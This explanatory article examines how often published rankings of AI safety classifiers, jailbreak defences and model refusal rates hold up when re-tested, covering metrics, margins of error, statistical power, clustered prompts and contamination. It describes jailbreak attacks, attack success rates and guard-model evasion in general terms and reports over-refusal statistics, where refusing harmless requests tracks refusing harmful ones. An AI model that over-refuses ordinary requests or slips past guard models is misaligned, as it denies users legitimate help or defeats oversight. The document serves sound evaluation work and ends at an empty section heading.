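# How Often Published Safety Classifier Comparisons Survive Replication at Larger Sample Sizes

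## Safety classifiers, how they are compared, and what counts as surviving a re-run

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use safety classifiers to catch harmful requests and answers. Research papers and public leaderboards rank these classifiers. These papers and leaderboards also rank defences against users who try to trick a model, and how readily the models themselves refuse requests. Anyone who picks the top-ranked system assumes that it would come first again in a second test.

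Nobody appears to have published a census of such re-tests. The evidence on how often rankings change comes from a convenience sample of scattered cases, in which each research team had its own reason for testing again. These cases support rough frequencies for particular kinds of re-test, but not a single rate for the whole field.

### What the comparisons rank

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, distinguishes input guards, which screen the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, from output guards, which screen the model's answer. An output guard can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request.

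A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get harmful output from a model that would normally refuse, and a jailbreak defence is any method meant to prevent it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defences into two groups. System-level defences add layers around the model, such as input and output filters, without changing the model itself. Model-level defences alter the model or its instructions, for instance through further training on hostile prompts. A guard model can be one component of a jailbreak defence, so the same product may appear in rankings of guard models and rankings of jailbreak defences.

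Refusal behaviour is a property of the chat model itself. A good model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, including those that only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found a correlation of 0.89 between their rankings by refusal of toxic prompts and by over-refusal, where 1 would mean the same order. A leaderboard that counts only refusals of harmful requests will therefore tend to rank the most over-cautious models highest.

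### The metrics

Suppose a guard model reads 500 items, meaning test prompts or conversations, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless items | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The usual metrics follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags: 160/200 = 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 30/300 = 10%. Some papers give specificity instead, which is 100% minus this figure.
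- Accuracy is the share of all items that it labels correctly: (160 + 270)/500 = 86%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 160/190 = 84%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 82%.

Most guard-model papers report F1 as their main result. F1 doesn't count the 270 harmless items that the guard correctly let through, so it changes with the proportion of harmful items in the test, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

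Attack success rate, the standard metric for jailbreak defences, also depends on the chat model's answers. If the 40 missed prompts reach a chat model that refuses 28 of them and gives harmful answers to 12, the attack success rate is 12/200, or 6%. But papers do not all divide by the same total. An attacker might try each of 200 requests ten times and succeed in 80 of the 2,000 attempts, with at least one success on 50 of the requests. The rate is then 4% per attempt and 25% per request.

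A comparison also needs a scorer, made up of a model, a rubric and a cut-off, to decide which answers count as harmful. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six scorers with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Agreement ranged from 56% for simple text matching to 90.7% for a large language model with a custom prompt.

Many scorers give only a yes or a no. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, object that an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker. They tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own scorer computes

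score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A willing but vague answer with ratings of 2 and 3 gets (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375. A scorer that looks only for refusals would record it as a complete success for the attacker.

### What a typical comparison looks like

Most published comparisons are small. *Position*, a critique of safety evaluation (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), puts the common test sets at 100 to 500 harmful prompts and cites papers that used subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159. The model usually answers each prompt once under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word fragment and so gives the same answer each time. One automated scorer then judges the answers. Few papers report a margin of error, although chance alone can change the order of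 close competitors on tests of this size.

Such papers often report narrow gaps. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters, reports F1 scores on nine test sets, and places the model within 1.7 points of the best average for harmful prompts. Small tests still have a practical justification. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that one widely used automated attack requires 256,000 passes through the model per prompt at its default settings, and that 50 prompts are enough to show a very large effect.

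A second test of the same systems is often hard to find. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with little overlap in the methods compared. *HELM Safety*, a 2024 Stanford University leaderboard by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, listed 24 prominent models. For 13 of them, neither the developer nor the tests' creators had published a result on any of the leaderboard's five tests.

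Six test sets recur throughout this literature:

- AdvBench: 520 harmful requests written by a language model, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions.
- HarmBench: 510 harmful behaviours from Mazeika and colleagues, 400 of them in text and 110 with images.
- JailbreakBench: 100 harmful behaviours from Chao and colleagues, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic.
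- StrongREJECT: 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, together with the graded scorer of Souly and colleagues.
- XSTest: 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe contrasts, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote by hand.
- OR-Bench: 80,000 machine-written prompts for over-refusal from Cui and colleagues, with a hard subset of about 1,000 and a further 600 toxic prompts.

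Some of the agreement between these sets comes from shared items, because AdvBench supplied 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours and a tenth of StrongREJECT's prompts.

### Five kinds of re-run

A re-run is a second test of systems that have already been compared, with a larger sample or at least one other change. If the systems' ranking reverses, the interpretation depends on what changed.

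| Re-run | What changes | What a reversed order can mean, besides chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, repeated or enlarged | The draw of items from the same source, or the random element in the model's answers | Nothing further |
| New items | The prompts, though not their type | One system had seen the old items, or close copies, in training |
| Different mix of items | The harmful share, or the balance of topics and languages | The systems have different strengths |
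| New scorer or setting | The scorer, its cut-off, the system prompt, the length of answers | The first scorer or setting suited one system better |
| Adaptive attacker | The attacks, which the tester adjusts to each defence | A defence blocked only the attacks on the original list |

The share of harmful prompts can vary widely between test sets, from 44% in XSTest to only about 7% in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that guard-model papers often use. Settings can also affect results. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of word fragments a model may generate could alter the attack success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not standardised this setting.

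Unlike the rest, adaptive attacks push scores in one direction, because an attacker who keeps the old prompts and adds new ones cannot do worse than before. Chao and colleagues therefore treat the success rate of attacks carried over from undefended models as only a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

Replicating a study, in the strict sense, means repeating its procedure on new data to see whether the result recurs. Only the repeated or enlarged test does this. Every other re-run changes a condition that the ranking may depend on, so a reversal doesn't show whether the first result was a fluke or the systems really rank differently under the new condition. Even exact repetition can fall short of replication. For example, running the same prompts through the same model with greedy decoding mostly checks that the software works.

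Nosek and Errington (2020) reject the strict definition of replication in *What is replication?*. They count a study as a replication if any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim, so a contrary result would have to lower confidence in that claim. Whether a re-run qualifies therefore depends on how broad the original claim is. A reversal on newly written prompts counts against the claim that guard A detects harmful prompts better than guard B, but not against the claim that A scored higher on XSTest. The narrower claim is safer but of little use, because guard models aren't deployed to screen XSTest prompts. Nosek and Errington also warn against deciding what counts as a replication after seeing the results, when it is easy to dismiss an unwelcome failure as "not really a replication".

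### Four grades of survival

Other sciences have not agreed on what makes a replication successful. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, went through 49 large replication projects and 97 methodological papers and extracted 50 different metrics. Some compare the size of an effect in the two studies. Others ask whether the second study finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction. For rankings of safety systems, four criteria cover most of what a reader wants to know:

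- The score holds if the two results for a system differ by no more than sampling error allows.
- The order of a pair holds if the system that scored better the first time does so again.
- First place holds if the same system leads the whole ranking.
- The difference stays statistically distinguishable if the same system is ahead and the gap in the re-run is too large to put down to chance, by convention at the 5% level.

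A ranking can fail a test that requires the same scores but pass one that requires every pair to stay in the same order. Röttger and colleagues sorted answers to safe prompts into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model refuses and then answers anyway. Counting partial refusals as refusals raises the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 from 38% to 59.6%. It also raises the rates of the other four configurations in the study, but the order of the five stays the same.

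A re-run can also preserve the order of two models while weakening the evidence for it, as in a case that Beyer and colleagues worked through. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT. Reading the counts off the published chart, Beyer and colleagues put the share of harmful requests correctly refused at 87.5% for o1 and 78.9% for Claude. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004). Human checks of the answers gave 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude. o1 still ranked first, but the smaller gap could easily have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.38).

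On XSTest, o1 answered 232 of the 250 safe prompts and Claude answered 222, but these results are not statistically distinguishable (p ≈ 0.12). A re-run could preserve or reverse their order, but a reversal would not overturn a finding, because the original comparison did not establish a difference.

### Pair flip rate and Kendall's tau

Two statistics measure how much a whole ranking changed between the first test and the second. The pair flip rate is the share of pairs of systems whose order reversed in the second test. Kendall's tau, a standard statistic, takes the number of pairs in the same order, subtracts the number in reversed order and divides by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for a complete reversal. Without ties, the pair flip rate equals (1 − tau)/2. Two unrelated rankings would on average have a tau of 0 and a flip rate of 50%.

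Take four invented guard models, with recall in per cent on a first test and on two alternative re-runs:

| System | First test | Re-run X | Re-run Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 81 | 79 |
| B | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| C | 83 | 79 | 76 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 58 |

Four systems make six pairs. In re-run X, only B and C change places, so the pair flip rate is 1/6, or 17%, and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. In re-run Y, only A and B change places, which gives the same two figures. But only Y changes the winner, so first place needs a separate grade.

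System D also makes the rankings look more stable than they are, because it scores so far below the others that its three pairs were unlikely to reverse. Among the three close competitors, one of the three pairs reversed.

Published rankings show the same pattern. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranks six models under 12 wordings of the scorer's instructions and reports a mean tau of 0.89, which is a pair flip rate of 5.5%, or less than one of the 15 pairs on average. The reversals are concentrated among the four middle models, while the safest and least safe models keep their ranks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under a range of test conditions. Google's Gemma-2-IT is always among the three safest, and the scoring set-up again affects the ranks of the middle models most.

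## Sample size: how often chance alone reverses a ranking

Suppose a research team tests two guard models on 100 prompts, then tests both again on another 100 from the same source. Even if nothing else changes, the scores will move a little, because each sample happens to contain slightly more or fewer prompts that a given guard gets wrong. If the two guards are close, this can reverse their ranking. How often that happens depends on the number of prompts, the true gap between the guards, and how often they disagree about a prompt.

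### The margin of error on one score

The standard error measures how far a score on a random sample typically lies from the score on the whole source. For a proportion p measured on n items,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A guard with a true accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points on 100 items (√(0.85 × 0.15/100)) and 1.1 points on 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

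A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it fails near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. If a defence stops all 100 attacks in a test, the interval for the attack success rate is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that no attack could ever succeed.

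Two other intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. Where s is the observed score and z is 1.96, its limits are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in n independent tries. It covers the true value at least 95% of the time and is usually a little wider.

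| Result | Simple interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 correct out of 100 | 78.0% to 92.0% | 76.7% to 90.7% | 76.5% to 91.4% |
| 0 failures out of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

Margins of error are wide at the sample sizes common in this field. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, and the exact confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because the model's answers vary between runs and real prompts differ from test prompts.

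The n in these formulas is often smaller than the total number of test items. Recall depends only on the harmful items, so XSTest measures it on 200 of its 450 prompts. If only 7% of items are harmful, as in ToxicChat, a sample of 1,000 contains about 70 harmful ones, and a recall of 80% has a standard error of 4.8 points. The margin of error for F1 has no equally simple formula, so researchers usually estimate it with the bootstrap. They redraw the test items at random, with replacement, a thousand times or more and see how much the score varies.

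### Comparing two systems on the same items

Readers often check whether two classifiers' confidence intervals overlap. This is a poor test of a ranking if both classifiers were tested on the same prompts, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. The gap between their scores comes only from prompts that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong.

On a test set of n items, let b be the number that only guard A gets right and c the number that only guard B gets right. The gap in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, checks whether b and c differ by more than heads and tails would in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact version calculates the probability that the coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c. When there are many disagreements, an approximate version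 calls the gap significant at the 5% level if (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84.

Suppose guard A has a true accuracy of 85% and guard B has 82%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of items. A alone must then be right on 9% of items and B alone on 6%. On 100 items, the expected gap is 3 points, with a standard error of √(0.15 − 0.03²)/√100 = 3.9 points. B, the worse guard, leads outright in about 18% of tests and ties in about 8%, so it comes out ahead about 22% of the time if half the ties count as wins. On 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, and B's chance of coming out ahead, counted the same way, falls to about 0.7%.

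Two independent studies disagree if exactly one of them ranks B first. For two studies of 100 items each, the probability of disagreement is 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or about 34%. A re-run with 1,000 items reverses a 100-item result about 22% of the time, almost always because the 100-item ranking was wrong.

| Items in the first test | Worse guard leads | Re-run of the same size reverses the order | 1,000-item re-run reverses the order | First test finds a significant gap |
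|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 34% | 22% | 12% |
| 250 | 11% | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 500 | 4% | 8% | 5% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 69% |

The values in the last column are much lower than those in the others. With 500 items, the better guard ranks first 96% of the time, but the test has only a 41% chance of finding a significant difference. A ranking can therefore be quite likely to hold even when the difference is not significant, and a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two systems are equal.

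Small studies that find a significant gap tend to exaggerate it. On 100 items the two guards will typically disagree about 15 times, and the exact test then gives a significant result only if the split is at least 12 to 3. That split is a gap of 9 points, three times the true one. A larger re-run would probably find the same order but a smaller gap.

If the two guards' scores come from different papers that used different sets of 100 prompts, the standard error of the gap rises from 3.9 to 5.2 points and the worse guard leads 28% of the time. In this example, each separate set would need 1.8 times as many prompts to match the precision of testing both guards on the same set.

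First place is even less likely to hold up when several systems are close. If five guards are equally good, the winner of the first test has a one-in-five chance of winning the second. Its first score will also be too high on average, because it won by being the luckiest of the five. If all five have a true accuracy of 85%, and exactly one of any two is correct on 15% of items, the winner's score on a 100-item test will be about 3 points too high on average.

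### The case of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The models are now outdated, but the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the few published safety comparisons that other researchers have scrutinized statistically. Guan and colleagues claimed that reasoning models such as o1 both answered fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. To check this for o1 and Claude, Beyer and colleagues used counts they read off OpenAI's chart, which for StrongREJECT were 274 and 247 correct refusals out of 313.

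Their test, a two-proportion z-test, divides the gap by

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the success rate of both models together. On StrongREJECT the gap of 8.6 points is 2.9 standard errors. On XSTest the gap of 4 points is only 1.55 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Since OpenAI's claim requires an advantage on both tests, Beyer and colleagues concluded that the public data alone could not support it at the 5% level.

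The arithmetic is right, but the test assumes the two models answered different prompts. They answered the same ones, so a paired test would be more appropriate. The chart doesn't show which prompts each model failed, but the totals limit the range of possible p-values. On XSTest, o1 failed 18 of the 250 safe prompts and Claude failed 28. If Claude failed all 18 that o1 failed, the disagreements split 10 to 0 and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.002. If they had no failures in common, the split is 28 to 18 and p is about 0.18. The difference is significant if they shared at least 13 failures, which is possible. On StrongREJECT, p is at most about 0.01, so o1's lead is significant however the failures overlap.

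The StrongREJECT result had another weakness that more items would not have corrected. When people checked the answers, Claude's score rose by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5, so the automated scorer had underrated Claude more than o1. That kind of error does not average out, so a test ten times as large with the same scorer would have produced the same misleading gap with a smaller margin of error.

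OpenAI's claim still counts as having survived. Beyer and colleagues stress that the paper's findings as a whole remain sound, because it also reported tests on larger internal datasets. These datasets are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on them. A test with separate samples for each model would need about 820 safe prompts per model, more than three times as many as XSTest has, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap like the one on XSTest.

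### How many items are enough

That 80% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. With separate samples and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of items needed per system is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two systems' true rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 0.84 standing for the 80% power.

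In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined whether eight widely used test sets could detect a halving of a model's harm rate, from 1% of prompts to 0.5%. None came close to 80% power. Simulated comparisons detected the improvement 22.6% of the time with AdvBench (520 prompts), 18.7% with HarmBench (400 prompts), and 59.3% with the largest set, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

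On AdvBench, a model with a 1% harm rate gives about five harmful answers on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate gives two or three. Counts this small vary a great deal from sample to sample, so the comparison has low power, but it still usually ranks the two models correctly. If the prompts are independent, the safer model gives more harmful answers in about 13% of tests, and the two tie in another 10%.

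Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, but the existing sets are still too small. Even in the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails, a paired, one-sided test would need about 1,300 prompts, two and a half times the size of AdvBench.

Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them on the eight sets. The audit also applies them to tests of different things, since XSTest's safe prompts measure over-refusal and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The power figures therefore depend only on the number of items in each set and the assumed rate, and do not measure the quality of the prompts. The assumed rate has a large effect, and at 8% instead of 1%, four of the eight sets have enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

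Comparing two models also takes far more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful answer, so a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. The one-sided 95% upper limit for that score is 0.57%. But very safe models often tie, which leaves them unranked. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, and a model with half that rate has an even better chance, so most comparisons between the two would show no difference.

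Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, were much more confident that 200 items are enough. Their benchmark compares jailbreaking methods on 200 harmful questions. Each question has a checklist of details that a useful answer would contain, and a method's score is the average share of the checklist that its answers complete. To test whether 200 questions were enough, they drew bootstrap samples of 10 to 200 questions, 1,000 times for each size. The 95% interval narrowed quickly up to about 100 questions and more slowly after that, reaching an average width of 6.21 points at 200. They argued that 200 questions give more than 90% power to tell two methods apart, because the gaps between methods typically exceed 10 points.

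Part of that precision comes from the scoring. An interval 6.21 points wide implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. For a yes-or-no success rate of 30%, roughly what the best method scored, the standard error on 200 items would be 3.2 points and the interval about twice as wide. Partial credit varies less from question to question than all-or-nothing credit, and most methods had low scores, which also vary less. With yes-or-no scoring and separate samples, 200 items would give only about 64% power to distinguish success rates of 30% and 20%, and reaching 90% power would take about 390. Huang and colleagues' argument therefore holds for their benchmark but not for every 200-item test with 10-point gaps.

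The two analyses are compatible, because they concern very different gaps and base rates:

| True rates of the two systems | Gap | Items per system for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 points | 4,670 |
| 85% and 82% | 3 points | 2,400 |
| 92.8% and 88.8% | 4 points | 820 |
| 8% and 4% | 4 points | 550 |
| 30% and 20% | 10 points | 290 |
| 30% and 10% | 20 points | 60 |

These figures assume separate samples and yes-or-no scores. For the two hypothetical guards with accuracies of 85% and 82%, a paired test, which runs both guards on the same items, needs about 1,300 items instead of 2,400. A few hundred items are enough to tell a strong defence from a weak one, but the top systems in a mature ranking are often only 1 to 3 points apart, and telling them apart takes thousands of items.

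Choosing test items carefully can reduce the number needed. Beyer and colleagues cite work showing that 100 carefully selected questions can closely approximate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. An estimate accurate to within a few points is useful for tracking progress, but it would not establish the order of two models whose scores are closer than that.

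### Prompts that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that each item is an independent draw. Safety prompts often aren't, because people write them from templates or by paraphrasing. HarmfulQA, a set of 1,920 prompts, is an extreme example. Beyer and colleagues describe it as highly repetitive and mention 20 prompts that all ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others.

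Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and the correlation ρ describes how similar the results are within a cluster: 0 means no more similar than for any two prompts, and 1 means identical. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur shows that even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 with ten prompts per cluster and 3.4 with 25. With 25 per cluster, a test of 520 prompts carries only as much information as about 153 independent ones.

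When comparing two guards, the relevant correlation is the one within clusters in the difference between the guards' results. A cluster that only one guard can handle shifts the gap by many items at once, while a cluster that both handle equally well has no effect on it. In the earlier example, the worse guard leads in 0.7% of tests with 1,000 independent items. If the items come in clusters of ten and the correlation in the difference is 0.1, the 1,000 items provide about as much information as 526 independent ones, and the worse guard leads in about 4% of tests.

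Applying the correction to a published result requires knowing ρ, which few papers report, and Kaur's own values are illustrative. The correction also gives only an approximate interval. The exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials, so it would be wrong to use the effective sample size in it. Kaur recommends models that account for the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial.

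Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Kaur's example comes from the model card, or technical summary, of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported that it gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of them, or 1.2% (exact interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not include the number of harmful answers among the resulting 1,640. Users receive individual answers, and the rate of harm per answer cannbe calculated without that number. The 1,640 answers also shouldn't be treated as independent, since about half of the answers to one prompt went wrong. Kaur therefore asks for both the number of answers per prompt and the correlation between them in the reporting template.

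### What happened when researchers repeated their tests

Few teams have repeated a comparison of guard models under unchanged conditions. Three recent studies came close, and their results range from almost perfect stability to shifts of 10 points.

The most reassuring result comes from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which combines seven existing test sets into one benchmark, with about 200 items from each and equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Five general-purpose language models acted as content moderators, flagging each item or letting it pass. Hu then drew 200 random samples at each of several smaller sizes and compared the resulting rankings with the full one. With 50 items per test set, the average Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.992. (Spearman's correlation, like Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings are identical.) The order of the five models by F1 matched the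 full test in 92% of the draws. With 100 items per set, it matched in every draw.

The two figures are consistent. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9, so a swap in 8% of draws gives an average of 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.992. Each swap reverses one of the ten pairs, so the pair flip rate is 0.8%.

Hu's rate of ranking changes is low for two reasons. First, each test used 50 items from each of seven sets, or 350 in total, so the result isn't evidence about 50-item tests. Second, the models were far apart, with F1 scores of 82.4%, 79.3%, 73.3%, 63.9% and 44.3%. Only the first two were within 5 points of each other. A pair 3 points apart, like the invented guards, would change places in about 7% of 350-item tests, so the top two models alone could account for nearly all the changes Hu observed.

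The method also biases the results towards stability, because each smaller sample is part of the full set with which Hu compared it. With 50 items per set, a quarter of the full test, the variance of the difference between the sample score and the full-test score is 60% of what it would be if the full-size test used new items. The proportion is a third for samples of 100 and a seventh for samples of 150.

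Hu also ranked the models on the same items by calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy. This ranking was less stable than the F1 ranking. At 50 items per set, its average correlation with the full ranking was 0.872. Leaving out any one of the seven test sets never changed the F1 ranking, but leaving out the Aegis set lowered the correlation for calibration to 0.70. Hu did not include the benchmark's four dedicated guard models in the sampling exercise. If misses and false alarms count equally, two of them, Aegis 7B and Llama Guard 3, have average error rates of 17.7% and 19.7%. Those two would be much more likely to change places than most pairs among the five models in the exercise.

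Hu ran the same items with three random seeds, and the error rates hardly differed between runs. Their standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points and was usually zero, as one would expect from greedy decoding.

Results varied between runs in a more complicated test, despite greedy decoding. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed five guard models in front of two vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They used 100 HarmBench behaviours in eleven disguised versions each and counted a behaviour as broken if any version got through. They then ran the full grid of guards, models and defence settings twice more. Individual success rates moved by up to 8 points with one vision-language model and up to 10 with the other, with medians of 3.0 and 3.5 points. Results probably varied more than in Hu's repeats because each depended on a chain of model calls,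 and a single changed outcome among eleven could turn a blocked behaviour into a broken one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their test cannot resolve gaps of less than 10 points between guards. With each of the five guards working alone, there are 20 pairs to compare across the two vision-language models, and the published gap is below 10 points in 17 of them. Most of the ranking might therefore not hold up in another run.

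Comparisons within the same guard held up much better. The team added a second screening step to each guard's set-up and compared results on the same 100 behaviours before and after. In the published run, the attack success rate fell for all five guards on both vision-language models, by 7 to 29 points. Nearly every difference behind the paper's claims, including this one, had the same direction in all three runs. The one exception was an effect the team had already described as specific to one of the two models.

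The researchers also repeated the grid with the same settings on the next 100 HarmBench behaviours, which they had not used when designing the defence. Of 32 comparisons between the old and new behaviours, two differed at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The extra screening step again helped all ten combinations. With 100 items per result, the study therefore gave reproducible evidence about a large change to a defence, but almost none about which guard was best.

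The third study, *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports how often verdicts flipped on safe and unsafe examples for four models that judge the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The rates ranged from 0.4% to 8.9%, and each model flipped more often on the kind of example it judged less accurately. TS-Guard was right about 94.4% of safe examples and 74.7% of unsafe ones, and its flip rates were 0.7% and 8.6%. AgentDoG, which wrongly flagged most safe actions, had flip rates of 6.3% on safe examples and 0.4% on unsafe ones.

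Flipped verdicts partly cancel out. Suppose a guard's verdict flips on 9% of unsafe examples and is equally likely to flip in either direction. On 100 unsafe examples, nine verdicts flip, but recall typically changes by only √9 = 3 examples, or 3 points. On 1,000 examples, it changes by about 1 point. The instability that Zheng and colleagues found could therefore decide which of two guards with similar scores ranks higher on a small test, but would rarely matter on a large one.

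Researchers can reduce this part of the noise by asking for several answers to each item and averaging the results. With k answers per item, the variance of a score is roughly

(variance between items + variance within items/k) / n

More answers per prompt shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited answers to 100 prompts, the uncertainty from which 100 prompts were chosen remains, and only adding prompts reduces it. Beyer and colleagues point out that greedy decoding rules out averaging over answers. It can also make a model look safer than it is, since a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still produce harmful answers a significant fraction of the time under the more varied settings that real chatbots use.

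## Fresh test items: what happens to guard models on prompts they have not seen

Testing a guard model on more prompts from the same source only makes its score more precise, while prompts from a new source can change what the score measures. Guard models usually do worse on prompts from a new source, but their ranking may stay the same. The studies below therefore need to be checked for both how far scores fell and whether the ranking changed.

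### Three reasons for a lower score

One possible cause is contamination, which means that a guard's training data included the test items or close copies of them. Suppose a share c of the items leaked and the guard gets all of those right. If its true accuracy is a, it will score

c + (1 − c)a

A guard with a true accuracy of 80% scores 86% if 30% of the test items leaked into its training data and it classifies all of those correctly. It will then rank above a rival with a true accuracy of 84% and no leaked items, and fresh items will reverse the order. If the same share had leaked to both guards, the better one would still lead, but by less.

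A guard model can also learn cues that identify which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful. Researchers often assemble tests from collections that are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, such as a set of jailbreaks and an archive of office emails. A classifier that has learned to recognise office emails will label them correctly without judging what they ask for. This can happen even if no test item leaked into the training data, because new items from the same archive carry the same cue.

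The new prompts may also be harder, or of a kind the training data did not cover. In that case both scores are accurate, but for different kinds of prompt.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Scores fall even if the new prompts match the old ones in type and difficulty | Search the training data for near-copies, or write matched prompts |
| Dataset cues | Scores fall on any collection left out of training, even without copies | Leave out whole collections, or put harmless requests in the format of attacks |
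| Harder or unfamiliar prompts | Scores fall even for guards that cannot have seen the old test | Ask people to rate the difficulty, or add a few examples of the new type to training |

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom search it for copies of test prompts. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, could control for copies because they were evaluating their own company's detector. They group prompts that share at least about 80% of their five-character strings and keep each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The difference between the score on this split and the score on an ordinary random split estimates how much near-copies inflate the result. They note that this check is uninformative if the data contain no near-copies.

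When a classifier scores lower on new prompts, the cause is easy to misread without access to the training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports signs of memorisation in ProtectAI v2, a public detector of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to redirect it. The detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but did much less well on 200 JailbreakBench requests that none of the classifiers had seen. However, those requests ask for harmful content directly, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that ProtectAI v2 flags none of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. It would therefore have done badly on JailbreakBench even if it had memorised nothing.

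### Public and newly written prompts

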